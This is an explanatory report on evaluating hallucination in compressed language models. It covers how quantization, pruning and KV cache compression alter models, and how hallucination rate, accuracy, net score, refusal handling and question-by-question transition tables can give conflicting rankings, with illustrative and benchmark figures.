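# Measuring hallucination in compressed language models: why one score can mislead, and how to separate factual recall from fabrication

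## What compression changes and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. This takes a lot of memory and computing time, so developers often make compressed models, which store less than the original. Compression can also change which factual mistakes a model makes. These mistakes are usually called "hallucinations", a word that covers several different kinds of error.

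In this example, a team must choose one of three compressed models to deploy. A colleague has tested all three and the original on the same short factual questions, without supplying any documents, and put the results in a table. The models and figures are illustrative.

| Illustrative model | Change from the original | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60% |
| Model A | Weights rounded to 4 bits | 64% |
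| Model B | Some layers removed | 50% |
| Model C | Part of the KV cache discarded | 60% |

The rate here is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Model B's lower rate does not show that it is safer than the original, because it may have lost many of its facts and now decline more of the questions it can no longer answer. The table also does not show that the change to Model C was harmless, because Model C was tested only on short questions and the change matters most on long texts.

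### How compression alters a model

In *LLM Inference Unveiled*, Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) divide what a running model holds in memory into its weights and two kinds of activation, which are values computed afresh from each input. Temporary activations pass from one layer to the next and are then discarded. The key-value cache, or KV cache, keeps a record of every earlier token until the answer is complete, so the model need not process the whole text again for each new token. Compression can act on any of the three.

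Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. A model with 13 billion weights takes about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would take roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. The stored numbers are less precise, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values.

*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard round-to-nearest scheme. A group of neighbouring weights shares a scale (the gap between adjacent permitted values) and a zero point (the code that stands for zero). The system divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero point, and clips the result to the range 0 to 15. To use the weight, it subtracts the zero point from the code and multiplies by the scale.

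Suppose a group has four weights: 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. If the zero point is 8, the highest code, 15, is seven steps above the code for zero. Dividing the largest weight, 0.70, by seven gives a scale of 0.1.

| Original weight | Divided by scale | 4-bit code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 15 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | 5 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
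| 0.04 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The rounding is irreversible, as *AMS-QUANT* (2025) points out. Code 8, for example, could have come from 0.04, −0.03 or zero. The effect of the rounding depends on the input, because a layer multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds up the products. If the four incoming values are 1, 2, 3 and 5, the original weights give 0.60 and the restored ones give 0.40, a loss of a third. If the values are 5, 0, 1 and 0, the results are 3.62 and 3.60. The same rounding can therefore disturb the answer to one question while barely affecting another.

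One large weight can also make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If the first weight were 2.10, the scale would rise to 0.3, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Small groups limit this effect, and *any4* (2025) describes groups of 64 or 128 weights as usually a good compromise at 4 bits.

Many systems quantize only the weights and leave the activations at 16 bits. This saves memory and the time spent moving data, but the arithmetic is no faster because these systems must convert the weights back before multiplying. Activation quantization also rounds the intermediate values, which lets suitable hardware do the arithmetic in low precision. It is harder to do well because activations change with every input and some are far larger than the rest, which causes the same problem as the 2.10 weight. The label W4A4 means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, W4 alone means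 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W4KV4 means 4-bit weights and a 4-bit KV cache.

Pruning removes parts of the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish unstructured pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Structured pruning makes the model run faster on ordinary hardware, while unstructured pruning needs special software to do so. But structured pruning removes larger pieces, some of which may be critical, and developers often train the model further to repair the damage. An evaluator should know whether they did, since this extra training can change how readily the model declines a question.

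KV cache compression leaves the model's weights unchanged. The cache grows with every token of text, and on long documents it can take up more memory than the weights. A system can compress the cache by quantizing its entries, which makes them less precise, or by discarding some of them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* that discarding methods often keep the most recent tokens and the first few, then choose among the rest by signals such as how much attention the model has paid to each. They also warn that these rules may drop context that looks unimportant but turns out to be crucial. For example, a system might discard the entries for an exception clause on the second page of a contract if nothing refers to the clause until the user asks about it.

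### Stored facts and the text in front of the model

A language model answers using knowledge stored in its weights during training and the text it is given. Compression methods differ in which of these sources they may degrade.

Weight quantization and pruning can damage both a model's recall of facts and its ability to read a document and copy the right detail from it, because both depend on the weights. Activation quantization can also damage both, because every answer passes through the activations wherever its content came from. An average measure such as perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts ordinary text, may not show which ability has declined.

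KV cache compression mainly threatens a model's ability to use supplied text. The stored facts are still in the weights, and a one-line question leaves little in the cache to lose. But the cache also holds the question, the model's answer so far and any standing instructions, including an instruction to admit ignorance. If a system coarsens or drops those entries, the model could miss a fact that its weights still contain, or answer where it would earlier have declined. These are expectations based on how each method works, and only a test on the particular model can confirm them. They explain why the unchanged 60% for the illustrative Model C is weak reassurance. The questions came without documents, so they did not test the use of supplied text, which is the ability most at risk.

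### Exact speculative decoding as a control

Speculative decoding, a widely used way to speed up a model, should not change the model's answers at all, which makes it useful as a control. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) use a small draft model to propose several tokens, which the large target model then checks in a single pass. If the target gives a proposed token probability p and the draft gives it probability q, the target accepts the token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is larger than q. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q over all tokens, rescaled to add up to one.

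An example with two possible tokens, X and Y, shows why this works. Suppose the target gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft gives them 80% and 20%. The draft proposes X 80% of the time and the target accepts it three times in four, so X comes out 60% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the target rejects X and Y replaces it, because Y is the only token to which the draft gave a lower probability than the target did. The draft also proposes Y directly 20% of the time, and the target always accepts it. Y comes out 40% of the time in total, as it would from the target alone. The same result holds for any draft model, though a poor one makes generation slower.

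The team in the illustrative example could test the original model twice, once with ordinary decoding and once with exact speculative decoding. Any difference between the two scores would come from chance, numerical details of the computation or a fault in the set-up. If that difference were as large as four points, the four-point gap between the original and Model A would be weak evidence that rounding harmed Model A.

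Speculative decoding is a valid control only if the original model does the checking and the acceptance rule is not relaxed. It works equally well on top of a quantized model, but it then reproduces the quantized model's behaviour. *SpecPilot* (2026) reserves the word "lossless" for systems that check every token with the exact target weights, since a low-precision check can change tokens even where the choice was not close. "Lossy" variants relax the acceptance rule to gain further speed, which shifts the output distribution, as *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains.

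Even the exact method may not reproduce the original's answers word for word. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, promise the same distribution only "within hardware numerics". A tiny difference in arithmetic can change which of two closely matched tokens is chosen, and the answers may then diverge widely. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, therefore ask evaluators to state the numerical precision and what they count as equivalent. For a hallucination test, it is enough that the scores agree, even if the wording differs.

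### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks a model what year Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The true answer is 1911. A second user asks the same question but supplies a document that misprints the year as 1912 and tells the model to answer from the document.

| Answer | No document supplied | Document with the misprint supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "1911" | Factual recall | True but unfaithful |
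| "1903" | Fabrication | False and unfaithful |
| "1912" | Fabrication | False but faithful |
| "I don't know" | Abstention | Abstention |

Factual recall means giving a correct fact from the model's own weights, with no document supplied. Fabrication means stating something false or unsupported as fact instead of giving the true answer or admitting not knowing. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. An evaluator checks factuality against the world and faithfulness against the supplied document, whether or not the document is true. Both terms are needed to describe the answer "1912" in the second case, which is faithful but not factual because the model followed its instructions and the error is in the document.

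Some of the literature uses "fabrication" more narrowly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "factual fabrication" only for content that no real-world evidence can verify, and classes statements that contradict established knowledge as "factual inconsistency". Under that scheme, "1903", the year of Curie's physics prize, would be an inconsistency. The rest of this report uses the broader sense because both kinds of error do much the same practical harm by giving the user a false statement presented as fact.

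A wrong but hedged answer, such as "Possibly 1903, but I am not sure," is a borderline case because it does not present the date as settled. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts such a reply as an error but not a hallucination, and treats "I don't know" the same way. Other evaluators may simply mark the date wrong. Either rule is workable, but a compressed model that hedges more or less than its original will score differently under each, so the team has to choose a rule before comparing the models.

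### Two meanings of "hallucination" and two of "recall"

Much of the confusion in published scores comes from changes in what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source, the word came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

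The same answer can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination by the summarization standard because it contradicts the passage, but not by the question-answering standard, because it is true. Some definitions combine the two standards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) counts content as hallucinated if it is either factually incorrect or not grounded in the context. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a third standard, which checks answers against the training data and the input and treats truth as a separate matter.

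Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state what it takes as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. These details matter for compressed models because summarizing long documents would strain the illustrative Model C, while short questions mostly test what Models A and B have retained. Two tables headed "hallucination" could therefore rank the three models in opposite orders and both be correct. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" alone only for the general subject or in the name of a score, and calls the particular events "fabrication" and "unfaithful answers."

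"Recall" also has two meanings. In "factual recall", it has its everyday sense of bringing a stored fact to mind. In "precision and recall", a pair of measures from search and classification, it means the share of relevant items that a system has found. Suppose a reference list holds ten facts about Curie, and a model writes a biography with eight claims, six of which are correct and match six different facts on the list. Its precision is six out of eight, or 75%, and its recall is six out of ten, or 60%. A shorter biography from the same model, with two correct claims from the list, would have 100% precision and 20% recall, even though the model's stored knowledge is the same. For long answers, "claim precision" therefore means the share of claims that evidence supports, "coverage" means the share of the reference list that the answer contains, and "recall" keeps its everyday sense.

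## Scoring short answers: correct, wrong and unanswered

The colleague's table gave each model one hallucination rate but left out how many questions the model got right, got wrong or declined. The team can get these counts by grading each answer separately, then use them to calculate all the usual scores and see why they conflict.

### Four grades for a short answer

The colleague used the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives every answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8.

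| Grade | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the reference answer or means the same | "24.8" |
| Partly correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
| Wrong | Contradicts the reference answer or differs in meaning | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer, admits not knowing or asks for more context | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

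Three of the four grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Jackson and colleagues added the fourth, partly correct. Without the "not attempted" grade, a wrong answer and "I don't know" would count as the same failure, so a model would lose nothing by guessing.

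AA-Omniscience also has rules for borderline replies. A reply that admits not knowing counts as not attempted, even if it then suggests the right name. "1.5" is wrong if the answer is software version "1.5.0". The rules on extra digits conflict. Under the instructions, "100.2 million" is correct for a reference answer of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct for 28 million. A compressed model's grades could therefore change with its hedging or the number of digits it gives.

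A blank reply also counts as not attempted. If compression damaged a model so badly that it sometimes produced no text, the fault would look like caution. The team should therefore count blank replies separately from replies such as "I don't know".

### Five scores from the same counts

In the formulas below, c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of questions not attempted. N is the total number of questions, c + p + i + a.

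| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | How often a question gets the right answer |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | How often a question gets a wrong answer |
| Error rate when answering | i / (c + p + i) | How often an answer, once given, is wrong |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | How often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |
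| Net score | 100(c − i) / N | Right answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions |

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and zero means equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. They based it on a suggestion in the SimpleQA paper to give one point for a correct answer, give none for an abstention and deduct points for a wrong answer. They deduct one point, although the harm from a wrong answer varies from one use to another.

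Partly correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator, so a model that gives many vague but accurate answers will have a lower rate.

Published tables often give accuracy and the hallucination rate but not the wrong-answer share. A reader can recover it, because the hallucination rate applies only to the questions that the model did not get right:

wrong-answer share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

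For example, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 40% of questions, or 20% of the total. Its net score is 60 − 20 = 40.

### The illustrative example in counts

The team now tests all four models itself on 1,000 new questions. It instructs each model to decline when unsure and adds two pages of formatting rules after each question. The results differ from the colleague's because both the questions and the prompt are new. The longer prompt affects Model C most, because the system discards so much of that model's cache that the question is often gone before the model replies, and its reply is usually a request for more information. No answer is partly correct. All the figures are illustrative.

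| Illustrative model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Model A (weights rounded to 4 bits) | 300 | 280 | 420 |
| Model B (some layers removed) | 460 | 330 | 210 |
| Model C (part of the KV cache discarded) | 20 | 10 | 970 |

These counts produce the following scores.

| Illustrative model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Error rate when answering | Hallucination rate | Net score |
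|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 25 |
| Model A | 30% | 28% | 48% | 40% | 2 |
| Model B | 46% | 33% | 42% | 61% | 13 |
| Model C | 2% | 1% | 33% | 1% | 1 |

Model A gives 30 more wrong answers than the original and 200 fewer right ones, yet its hallucination rate is lower, at 40% against 50%. It does worse on the other four scores, and nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong.

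Model C has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but it is almost useless on this test. Its accuracy is also a poor measure of what it knows, because accuracy counts only the facts a model produces under the test conditions, and Model C seldom has access to the question.

The ranking of Models A and B also depends on the score used. Model A does better on hallucination rate and wrong-answer share, while Model B does better on accuracy, net score and error rate when answering. Model A declines twice as many questions, so it gives a wrong answer to fewer of the questions it is asked (28% against 33%). But when it does answer, it is wrong more often than Model B (48% against 42%).

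### Why a worse model can have a lower rate

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so its denominator differs between models. The original failed on 500 questions and Model A on 700. The 200 additional failures consist of 30 more wrong answers and 170 more unanswered questions. These are net changes, and only a question-by-question comparison can show how individual answers changed. Wrong answers make up 50% of the original's failures but only 15% of the additional ones, so the additional failures lower Model A's rate.

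A compressed model's hallucination rate falls whenever wrong answers make up a smaller share of its added failures than of the original's failures. Model A lost 200 correct answers, so it could have given up to 99 more wrong answers than the original and still had a rate below the original's 50%. Model B has only 40 more failures than the original, but its rate rises to 61% because it gives 80 more wrong answers and declines 40 fewer questions.

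The same arithmetic can make an improved model look worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two models from the AI company Anthropic on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, against 65.4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6%. The hallucination rate was therefore nine points higher, while the wrong-answer share, worked out with the formula above, rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. About four of the nine points come from the smaller denominator, which counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Fable 5.1's extra right answers and extra wrong answers cancelled out, so the two models had the same net score.

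Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, also improved its score on AA-Omniscience, by 7 points over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

The figures for Fable 5.1 also show why an evaluator should work from the formula and not from a description of it. Artificial Analysis describes the 72.6% as the share of missed questions that the model attempted, but that share works out to 80%. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of all questions and got 67.2% right, so it attempted and missed 26.2%, out of 32.8% missed in total. Partly correct answers would explain the difference if they made up about 2.4% of its answers, because they count as attempts but not as wrong answers.

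A lower hallucination rate is an improvement when accuracy has not fallen. The model then fails on no more questions than before and gives wrong answers to a smaller share of those, so it gives fewer wrong answers overall. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy 4 points higher. Someone comparing a compressed model with its original can likewise check accuracy before calling a lower hallucination rate an improvement.

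### Leaving refusals out of the denominator

Some evaluators report accuracy only for the questions a model attempted. SimpleQA calls this "correct given attempted". In the example, no answers are partly correct, so the formula is c / (c + i).

| Illustrative model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on attempted questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 750 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
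| Model A | 580 | 30% | 52% | 22 points |
| Model B | 790 | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| Model C | 30 | 2% | 67% | 65 points |

Leaving out refusals raises every score, because it removes only questions the model did not get right. Scores rise most for models that decline often. Model C now ties with the original, although the original got 500 questions right and Model C got 20. A model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 999 would score 100%.

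The smaller denominator also means that the models are no longer scored on the same questions. If Model A declines the hardest questions and the original attempts them, Model A's 52% comes from an easier set than the original's 67%, and the true gap is wider than 15 points. The error rate when answering has the same weakness, since here it is 100% minus the accuracy on attempted questions. It still helps users judge how far to trust an answer, but a report should always put the share of questions attempted next to it.

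SimpleQA addresses this with the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. The F-score is low if either accuracy is low, and it simplifies to 2c divided by the sum of N and the number of questions attempted. The original scores 57%, Model B 51%, Model A 38% and Model C 4%, so Model C no longer appears tied with the original. Jackson and colleagues prefer their net score because it penalizes each wrong answer directly.

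A scoring script can also drop refusals by accident. It might look for a short answer in each reply and skip any reply without one, such as "I don't know." The reported accuracy then covers only attempted questions. To catch this, the team can check that the counts for the four grades add up to the number of questions it asked.

### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, and kept those that were difficult for leading models. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The models receive no documents and cannot use search or other tools.

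Jackson and colleagues prompted the model to make clear when it did not know an answer or needed more context, adding that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This instruction affects every score that depends on refusals. A prompt that required an answer would probably turn many refusals into wrong answers and a few into right ones, so results from the two prompts would not be comparable. They used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, as the grader because its grades matched those of human graders more closely than did those of the three other models they tried.

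Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models. The table shows three, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They report all three accuracy figures, and the hallucination rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The wrong-answer shares and the two approximate net scores are calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

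| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. Despite its high accuracy, Grok 4 had a net score only slightly above zero because its hallucination rate was 64%, which shows how much refusals can matter.

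Leaving aside partly correct answers, Haiku was wrong on about 58% of the questions it answered, and GPT-5 on about 56%. Haiku's score of 26% makes it look far more trustworthy than GPT-5, at 81%, because Haiku answered far fewer questions and so gave fewer wrong answers in total. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Haiku may suit a system that can pass declined questions to a search tool. Without such a tool, Haiku would give the user the right answer to about one question in six.

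Among open-weight models, larger ones tended to have higher accuracy but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. These models were trained separately rather than compressed from one another, so the finding is only indirect evidence about compression. It suggests that a model's factual recall can vary independently of its tendency to decline questions it can't answer correctly.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the net score. A model that declined every question would score zero, and because only three of the 36 models scored above zero, it would have ranked fourth. They consider such a model unlikely in practice. The lowest attempt rate among the models they tested was 42% of the questions, and the next lowest was 65%.

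### A small model with a 1% hallucination rate

Six months later, in May 2026, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion weights. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives its net score as −1, the highest for its size, and explains that the model declined the vast majority of the questions. Other models with fewer than 2 billion weights mostly guessed, and scored between −70 and −89.

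In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. At that rate, the model's share of wrong answers cannot be much more than 1%. Its published net score, which is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, was −1, so its accuracy was close to zero. Allowing for rounding, the model could have got at most about 1% of the questions right, or 60 out of 6,000.

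At least one reader took the low rate as a sign of great knowledge. On OpenBMB's Hugging Face page for the model, a user asked why it was beating much larger models and called it "almost the ideal Database/Knowledge Retrieval Engine". An unsigned reply, apparently from the developers, explained that a small model can achieve such a figure by often refusing to answer, and recommended reading the figure alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered.

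OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, was less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, with a hallucination rate of 22% and a net score of −12. Those figures imply that it got about 20% of the questions wrong, or about seven in ten of those it attempted. Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model from Alibaba, got twice as many right (16%), but its net score of −53 implies that it got about 69% wrong, more than three times as many as MiniCPM5-2B.

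A heavily pruned model that kept its habit of admitting ignorance could end up with figures like those of MiniCPM5-1B.

### Version 1.1 and the leaders in late 2026

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. The grader is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version even though the models have not changed, so version 1.1 scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

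A different model leads on each score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings, which have no exact date but are from October 2026 or later.

| Score | Leader | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |
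| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Based on the rounded figures, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting gets 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Whether the extra right answers are worth the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

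Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, which at that hallucination rate means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may still recall many facts, unlike MiniCPM5-1B, but the hallucination rate alone would not distinguish the two models.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall Intelligence Index, counting accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. Accuracy contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and the share of failures that were not wrong answers contributes up to 5. A model that declined every question would get all 5 of those points. In the illustrative example, the original would earn 7.5 points, Model B 6.5, Model A 6.0 and Model C 5.1. Model C would earn more than two-thirds as many points as the original despite giving one twenty-fifth as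 many right answers.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so developers cannot train models on them, but it publishes a sample. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. The team could therefore run the public questions on its original and compressed models to estimate their overall scores fairly well. Jackson and colleagues warn that the public sample released with the first version was too small for reliable results on single subjects. A team worried about one field, such as law, would need more questions from that field.

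## Comparing the compressed model with its original, question by question

Model B gives 40 fewer right answers than the original and 80 more wrong ones. These totals do not show how many questions the original got right and Model B got wrong, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. All four models answered the same 1,000 questions, so the team can compare the grades question by question and count the changes.

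### A table of transitions

Each question has two grades, one for the original's answer and one for the compressed model's. No answer in the example is partly correct, so there are three possible grades and nine combinations. The rows below show the original's grade, and the columns show Model B's. The figures are illustrative.

| Original's result (illustrative) | Model B correct | Model B wrong | Model B unanswered | Total |
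|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 420 | 60 | 20 | 500 |
| Wrong | 25 | 205 | 20 | 250 |
| Unanswered | 15 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Total | 460 | 330 | 210 | 1,000 |

An answer is lost if the original model got the question right and the compressed model did not, and gained if the reverse is true. A lost answer is a loss to falsehood if the compressed model gives a wrong answer instead, and a loss to silence if it gives none.

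Of the questions the original model answered correctly, Model B answered 60 wrongly and declined 20. It also correctly answered 40 questions that the original had not, 25 of which the original got wrong and 15 of which it declined. Model B's total of correct answers therefore fell by only 40, even though it lost 80 that the original had right. Model A has a different pattern.

| Original's result (illustrative) | Model A correct | Model A wrong | Model A unanswered | Total |
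|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 280 | 60 | 160 | 500 |
| Wrong | 12 | 180 | 58 | 250 |
| Unanswered | 8 | 40 | 202 | 250 |
| Total | 300 | 280 | 420 | 1,000 |

Of the questions the original model answered correctly, Model A got 220 (44%) wrong or left them unanswered, and Model B did so on 80 (16%). Each model gave false answers to exactly 60 of these questions. Those 60 are 75% of Model B's losses but only 27% of Model A's, because Model A also left 160 questions unanswered. The percentages alone make Model B look far more prone to fabrication, so a report should also give the number of correct answers that became false.

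Compressed models can also give new wrong answers to questions that the original declined. Model B did this on 65 questions, more than half of its 125 new wrong answers, and Model A did it on 40. Model A also declined 58 questions that the original had got wrong, compared with 20 for Model B, which is the main reason Model A's total of wrong answers rose by only 30.

Model C got 20 questions right, so it lost at least 480 of the original's 500 right answers. It gave only ten wrong answers, so it left nearly all of those lost questions unanswered. This happened because the question was missing, not because the model had lost the fact. A transition table records only what a model answers, so the team needs other tests to find out whether the model still stores a fact it no longer gives as an answer.

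Some answers change even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose between options, measures this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and question orders. The team can do the same with its speculative decoding control, by making a transition table that compares two runs of the original model. If the original gets ten questions wrong on the second run that it got right on the first, a similar number of losses in a compressed model would be weak evidence of damage.

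A compressed model can also seem to have lost an answer when it has only formatted it incorrectly. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, asked damaged models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the replies marked wrong broke this template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. When the models had to write just the answer, 0.2% of the errors were of this kind. A team that needs answers in a fixed format should grade format and content separately.

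### Answer flips

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler count of "flips", answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original model's, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped. Model B's 80 losses and 40 gains would count as 120 flips, or 12% of the questions, although its accuracy fell by only four points.

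It is surprising that compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. On a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this balance to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. The gap is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones.

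This balance depends on having few options. When a model writes its own answer, a wrong answer can change into many other wrong answers, so gains should be rarer and the drop in accuracy should reflect more of the damage. The number of flips also depends on how difficult the questions are. Dutta and colleagues found flips of only 2–4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that were fairly easy for their larger models.

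Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, collected from public results. The median share of questions that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

Two compressed models can also differ from each other in this way. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and found accuracies only 0.58 points apart. Yet about 9.1% of the problems were answered correctly only by the first version, and 8.5% only by the second. The team should therefore compare Models A and B directly before treating them as interchangeable on any group of questions.

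*GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) extends the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It tests three such models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit version of one model, Idefics3, scored 0.40 points higher than its original on a general test. But on POPE, which asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, the 4-bit version got 257 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and only 145 right that the original had answered incorrectly.

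Ten of the 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, with the compressed model doing better in five and worse in five. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-VL did worse than its original on POPE but better on another test of whether objects are present. Someone who ran only one of these tests could therefore have concluded that compression had increased or reduced hallucination, depending on the test.

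The main GHOST-Q tests made the models choose an answer, so they could not decline to respond. On open questions they can, and a flip count does not show whether a right answer was replaced by a false one or by no answer. Models A and B have 240 and 120 flips, but these counts do not show that each model replaced 60 right answers with false ones.

### Losses and confidence under mild compression

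In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers on individual facts before and after compression. They applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it. One test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short factual questions, which the models answered without being given any documents.

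Even mild compression cost Llama between 22% and 35% of the answers it had previously got right.

| Compression of Llama | Share of previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 22.3% |
| 30% of weights removed (Wanda) | 22.6% |
| 5% of layers removed (ShortGPT) | 35.0% |

These figures come from one model and three methods. Across all three models, the mildest setting of each method lost between 7.5% and 56.5% of the previously correct answers, so 22–35% is not a general estimate of the loss from mild compression.

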